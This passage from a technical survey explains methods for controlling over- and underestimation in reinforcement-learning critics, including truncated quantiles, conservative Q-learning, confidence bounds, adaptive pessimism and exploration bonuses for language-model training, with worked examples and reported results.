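If the pooled distribution is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, dropping the top 8% lowers its mean by about $0.16\sigma$, dropping 4% by $0.09\sigma$, and dropping 20% by $0.35\sigma$. Because $\sigma$ includes the real spread of returns as well as the critics' errors, TQC lowers the value of an action with variable outcomes even when every quantile is correct. Kuznetsov and colleagues say that little is known about how the spread of returns relates to overestimation.

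With 0/1 rewards and a pass rate of $q$, dropping the top fraction $d$ of the quantiles changes the mean from $q$ to $(q-d)/(1-d)$, or to 0 if $q$ is below $d$. At $d = 0.08$, a mean of 0.7 falls to 0.67 and a mean of 0.2 falls to 0.13.

This correction is exact when the grader accepts a fixed fraction of wrong answers at random and rejects no correct ones. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers, a prompt with a true success rate of 0.2 has a pass rate of 0.28, and dropping the top 10% of quantiles gives $(0.28 - 0.1)/0.9 = 0.2$. If the grader also rejects 30% of correct answers, the pass rate is 0.22 and the same cut gives 0.13, which is too low.

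The correction works only if it is applied once, but TQC truncates at every bootstrapped step. Over a stretch of text that doesn't change the chance of success, each 8% cut divides the predicted chance of failure by 0.92. If the value at the end of the stretch is correctly estimated as 0.7, the estimate 15 tokens earlier is 0.

TQC did well on simulated movement tasks. On Humanoid, the hardest one, it reached an average return of 9,540. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that uses the minimum of two critics, reached 7,760, and TD3 reached 5,400. Only part of this gain came from truncation, because TQC also had more and larger critics than SAC, and predicting quantiles helped by itself.

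The best number of quantiles to drop also depended on the task. It was five per critic on Hopper, two on Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, and none on HalfCheetah, where TD3 also did slightly better without its minimum. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise describes TQC as sensitive to this setting.

### Penalties on actions outside the data

In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why this makes overestimation worse. The critic trains only on actions in the dataset, but its bootstrapped targets use its value estimates for actions that the learned policy would take. An online system would try an overestimated action and discover the error, but an offline system cannot.

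Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the critic's usual squared-error loss. At each state in the dataset, the penalty lowers the estimates of actions the policy would choose and raises those of actions in the data:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb E_{a\sim \pi_D}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{a\sim \pi_D}\big[(\hat Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

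Here $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ in the data at state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a critic that stores each value separately, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_D(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose action A makes up 90% of the data and has a target of 0.5, while action B makes up 10% and has a target of 0.7, perhaps by luck. The policy picks B 90% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimate for B falls by $0.05 \times (9 - 1) = 0.4$ to 0.3, and the estimate for A rises to 0.54, so the policy now favors A.

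The average change under the policy is −0.36 in this example. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) equates the size of this change with $\alpha$ times the Pearson chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from the data. The change is zero when the policy matches the data, and bootstrapping adds up the changes from later states.

As the estimate for A shows, CQL can overvalue common actions. Kumar and colleagues prove only that the average estimate under the policy is no higher than its true value if $\alpha$ is large enough to cover sampling error. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as the dataset grows. Removing the term that raises estimates for actions in the data gives a lower bound for each action separately, but the bound is looser.

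The proofs assume that every action has nonzero probability in the data. If an action is absent, the formula divides by zero, and nothing in a table of values would stop its estimate from falling. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the squared-error term as holding up the estimates of actions in the data while the penalty pushes down the rest.

Kumar and colleagues report that CQL often reached two to five times the return of earlier offline methods, especially on data from a mixture of policies. But the penalty does not depend on whether the data came from a good policy. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, CQL's performance fell on two movement tasks as random behaviour replaced expert behaviour in the dataset. The loss of expert examples may explain part of that fall.

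*Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the idea to quantile critics. Its method, CODAC, penalises the predicted return quantiles of actions outside the data, whereas CQL penalises only the mean. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that every learned quantile is at or below the true one. This matters to a designer who cares about the worst outcomes, because a lower bound on the mean does not guarantee one on the lower tail. For a single 0/1 reward, a lower bound on the mean is enough, because the mean determines every quantile.

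One test found no benefit from the extra conservatism when the goal was average performance. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trains a quantile critic offline to schedule jobs so that they all finish as early as possible. The researchers replaced its CQL penalty on the mean with CODAC's penalty on the distribution, without changing the network, data or training procedure. At the best penalty strength, the average gap (the study's error measure) was 1.59% worse. Other moderate strengths made it 2.00% to 5.30% worse, and the strongest also made training unstable. The researchers apply this conclusion only to average performance and leave open whether CODAC would help with risk-sensitive goals.

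### Worst-case targets

Another way to lower a target is to assume that the environment is as unfavourable as the evidence allows. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal P$ of plausible models, each giving probabilities for the next state, and computes the target with the worst one. This is a robust Bellman target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal P} \mathbb E_{s' \sim P}\big[\hat V(s')\big].$$

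If plausible models can differ from the estimated one by moving up to $\delta$ of probability between next states, the worst model moves $\delta$ from the highest-value state to the lowest-value one. This lowers the expected next value by $\delta$ times the difference between those two values. For example, if the estimated model gives a 70% chance of reaching a state worth 1 and a 30% chance of reaching one worth 0, then $\delta = 0.1$ lowers the expected next value from 0.7 to 0.6.

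Worst-case targets become very low over many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an estimated 95% chance of success, and one failure ends it. The estimated value at the start is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If the true chance at every step could be 5 percentage points lower, the robust value is $0.90^{10} \approx 0.35$. This is correct if all ten estimates are 5 points too high, but if only one is, the true value is about 0.57.

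Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Model-Based Actor-Critic*, warn that taking the minimum over a set of models tends to make a policy too cautious. Their alternative, CMBAC, learns one value estimate from each of several models, drops the highest estimates and averages the rest. They chose this rule because they observed that a small fraction of the estimates were far too high while the others were reasonable. CMBAC needed less data than earlier methods on several tasks and was more robust in noisy environments. Averaging only the lower estimates helped on Ant but did not improve results further on Walker2d.

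TQC's truncation can also be read as a worst-case calculation. The mean of the returns left after dropping the top 8% is the lowest mean that reweighting all the returns can produce, if no return may receive more than $1/0.92$ times its original weight.

Text generation has no uncertainty about the next state, so a robust target for a language model must allow for errors in something else, such as the reward or the predicted values. The target's effect depends on which errors it allows for. DVPO's experiments compare it with a robust Bellman method.

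### The guarantee for fixed data

The strongest argument for conservatism comes from offline learning, where an action with few samples can look best by luck. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) trace much of the loss in this setting to "spurious correlation" between the choice of policy and the errors in the data.

Suppose there are 100 actions with 0/1 rewards. One has a mean reward of 0.6 and 10,000 samples, and the other 99 each have a mean reward of 0.3 and one sample. At least one of the 99 almost certainly earned a reward of 1, so a greedy rule chooses an action whose sample average is 1. A standard inequality gives error margins of about 0.02 for the well-sampled action and 2.04 for each of the others, and all 100 margins hold at once with 95% probability. Subtracting these margins from the sample averages leaves about 0.58 for the well-sampled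 action and at most −1.04 for the others, so the lower-bound rule chooses the better action.

The general proof takes three steps. Let $\hat\mu_i$ be the estimate of action $i$, $b_i$ its margin and $\mu_i$ its true value. The rule picks the action $j$ with the highest $\hat\mu_i - b_i$. If all the margins hold, then for any other action $c$,

$$\mu_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_j - b_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_c - b_c \;\ge\; \mu_c - 2b_c.$$

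The first inequality holds because $b_j$ is a valid margin, the second because the rule preferred $j$, and the third because $b_c$ is a valid margin. The chosen action is therefore at most $2b_c$ worse than $c$. This bound depends only on the margin of $c$, so poor data on the other actions does not weaken it.

Jin and colleagues prove the same kind of result for sequences of decisions. They subtract a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from the estimate at each step $h$ and show that, if the margins hold, the learned policy's loss relative to the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is at most

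$$2\sum_{h} \mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation is taken only over states and actions that the optimal policy would visit, so the dataset may cover everything else badly. Many earlier guarantees required good coverage everywhere. The paper also constructs valid margins for a class of problems with linear structure and proves that no method can improve on the bound by more than factors that depend on the size of the problem. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) gives a related guarantee that a conservative update finds approximately the best policy within the part of the problem that the data covers.

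These guarantees depend on valid margins, which are hard to obtain for large neural networks. Jin and colleagues also assume that the recorded rewards come from the true reward function. A systematic grader error violates this assumption, and more data makes the result worse. If a grader accepts every answer containing "Certainly", then after 10,000 such answers the lower bound on their value is about 0.98, even if only one in ten is correct.

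### When another rule does better

The guarantee doesn't show that a lower bound is always the best rule for fixed data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a single choice among $k$ actions, where action $i$ has $n_i$ recorded rewards. They compare rules that pick the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

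A negative $c$ gives a lower confidence bound, a positive $c$ gives an upper one, and $c = 0$ gives the greedy rule.

The first comparison between the rules uses their loss on the worst possible problem. No rule can guarantee a loss much below $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number of samples for any action. Lower-bound, greedy and upper-bound rules all achieve this rate up to a logarithmic factor, so conservatism has no advantage by this measure.

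The rules can perform very differently on individual problems. The lower-bound rule does well if the data cover at least one good action thoroughly, but if they cover only bad actions, it picks one of them. The upper-bound rule does well if the data thoroughly cover every action worse than some good one, because it then rejects the known bad actions and tries something else. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem.

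Lower bounds still win more often when there are many actions. Suppose the data cover a random set of $m$ actions perfectly and include one sample of each of the others. The probability that the lower-bound rule has a smaller guaranteed loss than the upper-bound rule is at least

$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

This is 50% for two actions with $m = 1$, and 99.6% for ten actions with $m = 5$. The formula compares upper limits on the loss, but simulations of actual losses showed the same trend.

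Xiao and colleagues find one criterion that clearly favours lower bounds, the loss divided by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. The lower-bound rule stays within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result on this measure, but the greedy and upper-bound rules do not. This explains why the paper is consistent with Jin and colleagues' optimality result, which measures loss relative to how well the data cover the optimal policy. Both results favour conservatism when the dataset contains good behaviour, as records of expert decisions often do.

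### Conservative targets with regularised critics

A lower bound is harder to justify when the system can collect new data. Nauman and colleagues tested whether conservative targets still help online systems once the critic has other safeguards. They started from SAC and combined three groups of techniques.

The first group changed how conservative the target was, using clipped double Q-learning or one of two methods that adjust $\beta$ during training. The second group regularised the critic's network and included layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer; spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input; and weight decay, which shrinks the weights. The third group was meant to preserve the network's ability to learn, for example by periodically resetting all its weights.

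Nauman and colleagues tested $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ designs, with one of three options, or none, from each of three groups. They ran every design on seven movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and seven robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, with ten random seeds and at both 2 and 16 updates per step of new experience. They measured overestimation by comparing the critic's predictions with sampled returns, and overfitting by dividing the critic's error on held-out data by its error on training data.

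Averaged over the other techniques, designs without a conservative target generally did better on both the Control Suite and MetaWorld, although one method that switches $\beta$ between 0 and 1 was an exception on the Control Suite. Clipped double Q-learning helped with movement on the Control Suite but considerably reduced performance on MetaWorld. It also hurt performance on one Control Suite task, Hopper Hop, and neither resets nor layer normalisation could fix this.

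Across all the runs, overestimation had the strongest correlation with poor returns on MetaWorld and on the Control Suite tasks other than the two with a simulated dog. Layer and spectral normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to do so. On the dog tasks, the size of the critic's gradients predicted returns better, and layer normalisation was essential. Overfitting was higher with 16 updates per step, but its relation to returns varied from task to task.

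These results suggest that some of the overestimation that conservative targets correct comes from unstable network training, which a designer can address directly. However, they cover only SAC with online data and no deliberate reward errors. The best regulariser also varied. Layer normalisation did very poorly on MetaWorld. In a small test with camera images, three seeds and a different algorithm, it raised the Hopper Hop score from 74.6 to 116.3 but lowered the Acrobot Swingup score from 172.9 to 87.6.

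## Optimistic estimates, and adjusting the direction during training

When a system collects its own data, some overestimation can be useful. The system tries the actions it overestimates, and the results correct its estimates. Underestimates tend to last because the system is less likely to try those actions. Too much optimism wastes trials on bad actions, so several methods adjust the direction of the bias during training.

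### Upper confidence bounds

The classic way to overvalue rarely tried actions is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), a paper on exploration in language-model reasoning, gives it as

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left(\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_a}}\right),$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average reward from action $a$ so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the system has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of tries. The square root is the exploration bonus, which shrinks as the system gathers evidence about the action.

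Suppose a system has tried action A 90 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and action B 10 times, with an average of 0.3. The bonuses are 0.32 and 0.96, so A scores 0.92 and B scores 1.26, and the system tries B. If B's true average is 0.8, the system has found a better action. If B keeps averaging 0.3, 15 more tries bring its score below A's. The system then returns to A, having earned about 4.5 less reward than if it had chosen A throughout.

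*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the bonus is an upper limit on the estimation error that holds with high probability. Let $a$ be the chosen action, $b_a$ its bonus and $*$ the best action. If all the limits hold, then

$$\mu_* \;\le\; \hat\mu_* + b_* \;\le\; \hat\mu_a + b_a \;\le\; \mu_a + 2b_a.$$

The chosen action is therefore at most $2b_a$ worse than the best one. Each try of that action shrinks $b_a$, so the system cannot keep choosing a much worse action, and its total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries.

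The lower-bound rule for fixed data has a similar proof, but its loss depends on the margin of the best action, while the UCB rule's loss depends on the margin of the chosen action. If the system cannot collect more data, the chosen action's margin never shrinks, and the UCB rule tends to pick whichever action has the fewest samples.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Counting tries is impractical when a system rarely visits the same state twice. A simpler option is to start the critic's estimates too high, so that actions look good until the system tries them. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that subtracting a constant from every reward has the same effect.

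In a task that never ends, adding $b$ to every reward raises every true value by $b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = b/(1-\gamma)$. The differences in value between actions stay the same, so the best policy does too. But a new critic usually predicts values near 0 whatever $b$ is. Starting from 0 with the shifted rewards is equivalent to starting from $-b/(1-\gamma)$ with the original ones, so a negative $b$ gives an optimistic start and a positive $b$ gives a conservative one.

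Suppose a task has one state, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. Action A always earns 0.2 and action B always earns 0.5, so B's true value is 5. A Q-learning system starts both estimates at 0 and has tried only A.

| Constant added | Estimate for A after many tries | Estimate for untried B | B's estimate on the original scale | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.8 | 0 | 10 | B |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | A |
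| +1 | 12 | 0 | −10 | A |

With the negative constant, A's target is $-0.8 + 0.9 \times 0 = -0.8$, because B's estimate of 0 is the highest for the next step. B is now rated above A, so the system tries it. Without a constant, a system that always takes the highest-rated action never tries B, and the positive constant puts A's estimate even further above B's.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step may change the best policy if the system can affect when an episode ends. A negative constant favours short episodes, and a positive one favours long episodes.

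Sun and colleagues tested positive constants in offline learning with CQL and BCQ, an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the actions in the data. Over ten runs, a positive constant (usually 8) improved learning and a negative one made it worse. The best size varied, with 1 working better on one Hopper dataset and 50 on one Walker dataset. In both Hopper and Walker, a fall ends the episode, so a positive constant also rewards staying upright, which may explain part of the gain.

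For online learning, they trained three critics with constants of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 and picked one at random for each episode to guide the policy. This did better than TD3 on all five movement tasks. On most of them it also did better than three critics without constants, so the extra critics alone do not explain the improvement.

Sun and colleagues' last experiment shows how an exploration bonus can make a critic conservative. Random network distillation trains one network to predict the outputs of a fixed random network and adds the prediction error to the reward as a bonus, because the error is larger in unfamiliar situations. At the start of training everything is unfamiliar, so the bonus acts like a positive constant. On five exploration tasks, DQN, a deep-network version of Q-learning, did worse with this bonus than without it. Subtracting 1 or 1.5 from the bonus, which kept it negative,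 gave better results than plain DQN. They also point out that a system receives the bonus only after visiting a new state, whereas an optimistic starting value encourages the first visit.

A constant has no such effect in GRPO, which has no critic to initialise, and it cancels in the advantage.

### Optimistic actors, upper quantiles and noise

Actor-critic methods can combine optimism in choosing actions with conservatism in training the critic. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method of this kind, optimistic actor-critic (OAC). OAC trains an exploration policy to maximise an upper bound on the value, but its critics learn from the lower of two estimates, so an overestimate can influence which data the system collects without directly entering the critics' targets.

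In their tests, OAC earned higher average returns than SAC on Ant (4,761 against 3,421), Hopper (2,896 against 2,237) and HalfCheetah (11,723 against 10,815). The two methods' returns were within about 4% of each other on the other four tasks.

Another way to make estimates optimistic is to use a quantile critic and rank actions by the average of their highest quantiles. Early in training, the predicted quantiles are spread out partly because learning is incomplete, so a high upper quantile may indicate an action worth trying. The main objection is that noisy rewards alone also produce high upper quantiles.

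Suppose one reply always scores 6 out of 10 and another scores 0 or 10 with equal probability. The top quarter of scores averages 6 for the steady reply and 10 for the variable one. A system that ranks replies by this average picks the variable reply however often it has tried it, and loses one point per try on average. A UCB bonus, by contrast, would shrink with repeated tries. Sun and colleagues mention the best-known version of this failure, the "noisy TV", where a system that seeks out surprises keeps watching random static.

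With 0/1 rewards, optimistic estimates instead create ties. If a response passes with probability $p$, the average of the top fraction $d$ of its returns is $\min(1, p/d)$. This average never ranks a less successful response above a more successful one, but at $d = 0.25$, responses that pass 30% and 90% of the time both score 1.

One answer to the objection is to reduce the bonus over time. Suppose the system ranks replies by their mean plus $c$ times the gap between the top-quarter average and the mean. The variable reply then scores $5 + 5c$, so the system prefers it only while $c$ is above 0.2. Lowering $c$ towards zero eventually ends the mistake, but it does not prevent the early losses, and lowering it quickly may end exploration too soon.

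Another answer is to separate uncertainty due to limited data from randomness in the scores. With enough data, two quantile critics should both predict scores of 0 and 10 for the variable reply. The spread of each critic's predictions measures the randomness, while the difference between the critics measures the uncertainty that more data could reduce. Moskovitz and colleagues base their bonus on this difference, though it can be small even when both critics are wrong.

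Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfall of Optimism*, instead randomise the risk criterion. The system repeatedly draws a new weighting of the quantiles, sometimes favouring the upper ones and sometimes the lower, so it has no lasting preference for noisy actions. In the example, it would choose the variable reply under some weightings and the steady one under others. As the weightings move closer to the plain mean, it would settle on the steady reply.

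### Choosing the direction during training

Whether optimistic or conservative estimates work better can depend on the task. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained both versions of the same system, the optimistic one did better on HalfCheetah and the conservative one on Hopper. Their method, Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), therefore chooses between two settings at the start of each episode. The optimistic setting uses the average of two quantile critics, which tends to be too high. The conservative setting subtracts about 0.71 times the gap between the critics from that average, whereas taking their minimum would subtract half the gap.

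TOP treats this choice as a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. It uses the change in return since the previous episode as feedback. If the return rises, the setting just used becomes more likely to be chosen again. For example, if both settings have a probability of 0.5 and the change times the learning rate is 0.1, the chosen setting's probability rises to about 0.55. This feedback takes little computation to obtain, but it is rough because a critic update made in one episode can affect the returns of many later ones.

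The table gives average returns over ten runs. It separates the effect of the bandit from that of the quantile critics.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with bandit only | TD3 with quantile critics only | TOP (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,445 | 5,003 | 5,899 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 12,477 | 11,170 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,458 | 3,392 | 3,688 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,832 | 4,560 | 5,111 |
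| Ant | 4,242 | 6,096 | 5,642 | 6,336 |

The bandit helped most on HalfCheetah and Ant and made little difference on Humanoid and Hopper. Moskovitz and colleagues compared TOP with both fixed settings only on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where it matched the better of the two. The main benefit there was not having to know the right setting in advance. The preferred setting also changed within runs. On Ant, TOP became more conservative until about halfway through training and then more optimistic.

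Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, measured the bias directly and found that it varied between tasks, stages of training and even random seeds. Their method, Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL), subtracts a weight $w$ times the average gap between the critics. With two critics, $w = 0.5$ gives the minimum. GPL adjusts $w$ using an estimate of the target's bias:

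$$\text{estimated bias} = \mathbb E\big[\,r + \gamma\,(\hat Q(s',a') - w \cdot \text{gap}) - \hat Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Here $(s,a)$ comes from stored data and $a'$ from the current policy. Cetin and Celiktutan assume that the critic is unbiased for stored actions, since the current policy did not select them for their high estimates. If the targets average 0.65 and the predictions for stored actions average 0.60, the estimated bias is +0.05 and $w$ rises. They acknowledge that this estimate can miss bias in the targets, because the critic trains on those targets and can learn the same bias.

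On Humanoid, SAC with GPL reached a return of 5,000 in under 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than ordinary SAC and 2.5 times faster than REDQ. REDQ is the fairer comparison because it also uses many critics and many updates per step.

On 12 tasks with camera images, replacing the minimum with GPL in the DrQ-v2 system raised the average score from 545 to 620 after 1.5 million frames. Cetin and Celiktutan then made the policy's objective more optimistic at the start of training by lowering $w$ by an amount that decayed from 0.5 to 0. They kept the original $w$ in the critic's targets. This change raised the average score from 620 to 640 after 1.5 million frames and from 720 to 744 after 3 million.

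*A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan, 2024) argues that GPL can overfit because it estimates the bias on data the critic has trained on. The paper's method, Validation Pessimism Learning (VPL), sets aside a small share of new experience in a validation buffer. It adjusts $\beta$, the weight on the critics' standard deviation, to minimise the squared difference between the conservative target and the critics' average prediction on this held-out data.

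They also show that the bias from a conservative target disappears only if the critics come to agree or $\beta$ falls to 0. In the experiments, the critics never fully agreed, which is a reason to adjust $\beta$ during training.

Nauman and colleagues added VPL, GPL and TOP to the same SAC-based system and ran each on 20 movement and robot-arm tasks with ten seeds. VPL did best, performing 48% better than the unmodified system with 2 updates per step and 27% better with 16. In a test on four tasks, setting data aside slowed learning at first, but after a million steps only the systems that set aside half their data were still behind. Setting aside about 3% gave most of the benefit.

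In their tests, a conservative system did better on Humanoid and an optimistic one did better on Hopper. Moskovitz and colleagues had found that a conservative system did better on Hopper, using a different version of the task and a different base algorithm. The best direction therefore depends on more than the type of robot.

Kobayashi (2024), in *DROP*, does without a separate control signal. DROP trains nine value estimates, four conservative, one neutral and four optimistic. Each estimate learns from a transformed version of the one-step surprise $\delta$:

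$$f_\kappa(\delta) = \frac{e^{\kappa\delta} - 1}{\kappa}.$$

At $\kappa = 1$, a surprise of +0.5 counts as +0.65 and one of −0.5 as −0.39, so good surprises raise the estimate more than equally large bad ones lower it. At $\kappa = -1$ the sizes are reversed, and as $\kappa$ approaches 0 the transformed surprise approaches the original. The policy follows the median of the nine transformed surprises. This median may come from an optimistic estimate at one step and a conservative one at the next.

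Kobayashi compared DROP with single optimistic, neutral and conservative critics on three robots in two simulators. The optimistic critic did well on one version of HalfCheetah, where a cautious policy tends to stand still. The conservative and neutral critics did better on one version of Ant, where the robot easily falls over. DROP matched or exceeded all three on every task. Part of the gain may come from using nine estimates instead of one, because the comparison did not include a critic with nine neutral estimates. Kobayashi also tuned the number and range of estimates before this comparison, but DROP still did better than SAC on three further tasks.

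None of these methods can use its control signal to detect a systematic grader error. If a grader accepts every answer that contains "Certainly", TOP receives higher returns, GPL and VPL compare the critic with targets that contain the same undeserved rewards, and DROP's surprises come from those rewards too.

### Exploration bonuses in language-model training

Language models also give less varied answers as reinforcement learning proceeds. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO training with drawing the same number of answers from the original model. GRPO solved new training questions faster at first, but the original model eventually solved more. The variety of GRPO's answers fell even on questions it had never solved, apparently because training on the solved questions also affected the others.

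They responded by adding a small multiple of a UCB-style bonus to the GRPO advantage. The bonus is $\min(1, 1/\sqrt N)$, where $N$ is the number of times the model has given that final answer to the question. They counted final answers because counting every possible text would be impractical, while the original model gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average.

A simplified model supports this choice. With $m$ distinct answers and $T$ tries, the total loss grows no faster than $\sqrt{mT\log T}$, however many reasoning texts lead to those answers. The proof assumes that learning from one text carries over to other texts with the same answer. If nothing carries over, the loss can depend on the number of texts.

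The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that it rewards repeated answers too many times. A UCB bonus is meant for settings where trying an action again gives new information, but here a single reward of 0 proves an answer wrong. The bonus for repeating that answer is still 0.71 at $N = 2$ and 0.5 at $N = 4$.

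Their best fix was to subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the exploration term is positive for answers given fewer than four times and negative for those given more than four times. On the easier training set they used a constant of 1, so the term was never positive and only penalised repetition. They set the term to zero when every answer in a group was correct, because it would otherwise have discouraged correct answers.

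The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on competition mathematics problems at the end of training. Each figure is a mean over three seeds. DAPO is a harder training set than MATH.

| Model and training set | GRPO | Plain bonus | Bonus minus constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 21.5 | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DAPO | 19.6 | 20.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 38.1 | 37.2 | 39.1 |
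| Qwen-2.5-7B, DAPO | 39.9 | 39.2 | 41.9 |

The plain bonus helped Llama and slightly hurt Qwen, while the version that subtracts a constant improved on GRPO in all four cases. Song and colleagues note that subtracting a constant does not change the average policy update. Its benefit therefore probably comes from its effect on individual batches.

A different method, which penalised answers that appeared more than once in the same batch, preserved more variety. At the end of training, the chance that at least one of 32 sampled answers was correct was 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO.

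Bonuses have another use when the system must also learn the reward function. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) studies training from preferences between pairs of responses. Its algorithm estimates a reward function from all the preferences collected so far and adds a bonus where the estimate is uncertain. New preferences can then correct the estimate.

Song and colleagues treated their automatic check as exact. If the grader made random errors, a single 0 would not prove an answer wrong, and grading the same answer again would be more useful. At a false negative rate of 0.3, a correct answer would fail three times in a row with probability 0.027. Repeated grading would not help against systematic errors.

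## Asymmetric losses and the mean-shift penalty

Designers can also bias a critic by penalizing errors in one direction more than errors in the other, which leaves its targets and data unchanged. If every target for a state is the same, the asymmetry does not affect the final prediction, because the critic can match that target exactly. If the targets vary, the prediction falls somewhere among them, and the asymmetry shifts it up or down. The bias therefore depends on the noise in the targets as well as on the loss.

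Below, $G$ is the target, $v$ is the critic's prediction and $u = G - v$ is the error, which is positive when the prediction is too low. Unless stated otherwise, the target is the final 0/1 reward and $p$ is the probability that it is 1.

### Quantile loss

The quantile loss at level $\tau$ is

$$\ell(u) = |\tau - \mathbb 1(u<0)|\,|u|,$$

where $\mathbb 1(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. A prediction that is too low costs $\tau$ per unit of error, and one that is too high costs $1-\tau$. Raising the prediction slightly therefore saves $\tau$ for every target above it and adds $1-\tau$ for every target below it. For a continuous distribution of targets, these effects balance when

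$$\tau\,P(G>v) = (1-\tau)\,P(G<v),$$

which holds when a fraction $\tau$ of the targets lie below $v$. The minimiser is therefore the $\tau$ quantile.

The balance depends on how many targets lie on each side of the prediction, but not on how far away they are. With 0/1 rewards, the prediction therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as $p$ passes $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.7$, the critic predicts 0 for a prompt with a success rate of 0.2, and 1 for prompts with success rates of 0.4 and 0.9. A single quantile would make a poor baseline, so quantile critics learn quantiles at many levels and average them, which recovers $p$.

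### Expectile loss

The expectile loss squares the error instead:

$$\ell(u) = |\tau - \mathbb 1(u<0)|\,u^2.$$

Distance now matters. The minimiser, called the $\tau$ expectile, is the point where the weighted average shortfall equals the weighted average excess:

$$\tau\,\mathbb E[\max(0, G-v)] = (1-\tau)\,\mathbb E[\max(0, v-G)].$$

With 0/1 rewards this becomes $\tau p(1-v) = (1-\tau)(1-p)v$, so

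$$v = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + (1-\tau)(1-p)}.$$

| Success rate | $\tau = 0.3$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.7$ | $\tau = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

At $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is half the squared error and the minimiser is the mean. At other levels, the predicted odds of success are the actual odds multiplied by $\tau/(1-\tau)$. At $\tau = 0.7$, the critic makes the same prediction as an ordinary critic that counts each success 2.33 times.

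With 0/1 rewards, a higher success rate always gives a higher expectile, so the loss never reverses a ranking by mean reward, but it can on wider scales. For example, a reply that scores 2 or 10 with equal probability has a mean of 6 and a 0.7 expectile of 7.6, so the loss ranks it above a reply that always scores 7.

Ghanem and Ghogho (2026), in *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, rearrange the balance condition to show the distance from the mean:

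$$v = \mathbb E[G] + \frac{2\tau-1}{1-\tau}\,\mathbb E[\max(0, G-v)].$$

The shift grows in proportion to the noise. For normally distributed targets with standard deviation $\sigma$, the 0.7 expectile is about $0.34\sigma$ above the mean, and the 0.7 quantile is about $0.52\sigma$ above it.

Many quantile critics, including the one from Zhu and colleagues, use a Huber version of the quantile loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and all predictions and targets lie between 0 and 1, every error falls in the quadratic part, so the critic outputs expectiles even though it was meant to output quantiles. Averaging the expectiles over evenly spaced levels no longer gives $p$. The average is about 0.64 when $p = 0.7$ and 0.28 when $p = 0.2$, so the Huber smoothing pulls estimates towards 0.5.

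### The mean-shift penalty

Zhu and colleagues' critic, DVPO, also has a mean-shift penalty to prevent persistent underestimation. The penalty is positive when the predicted mean return is below the target mean and zero when it is above.
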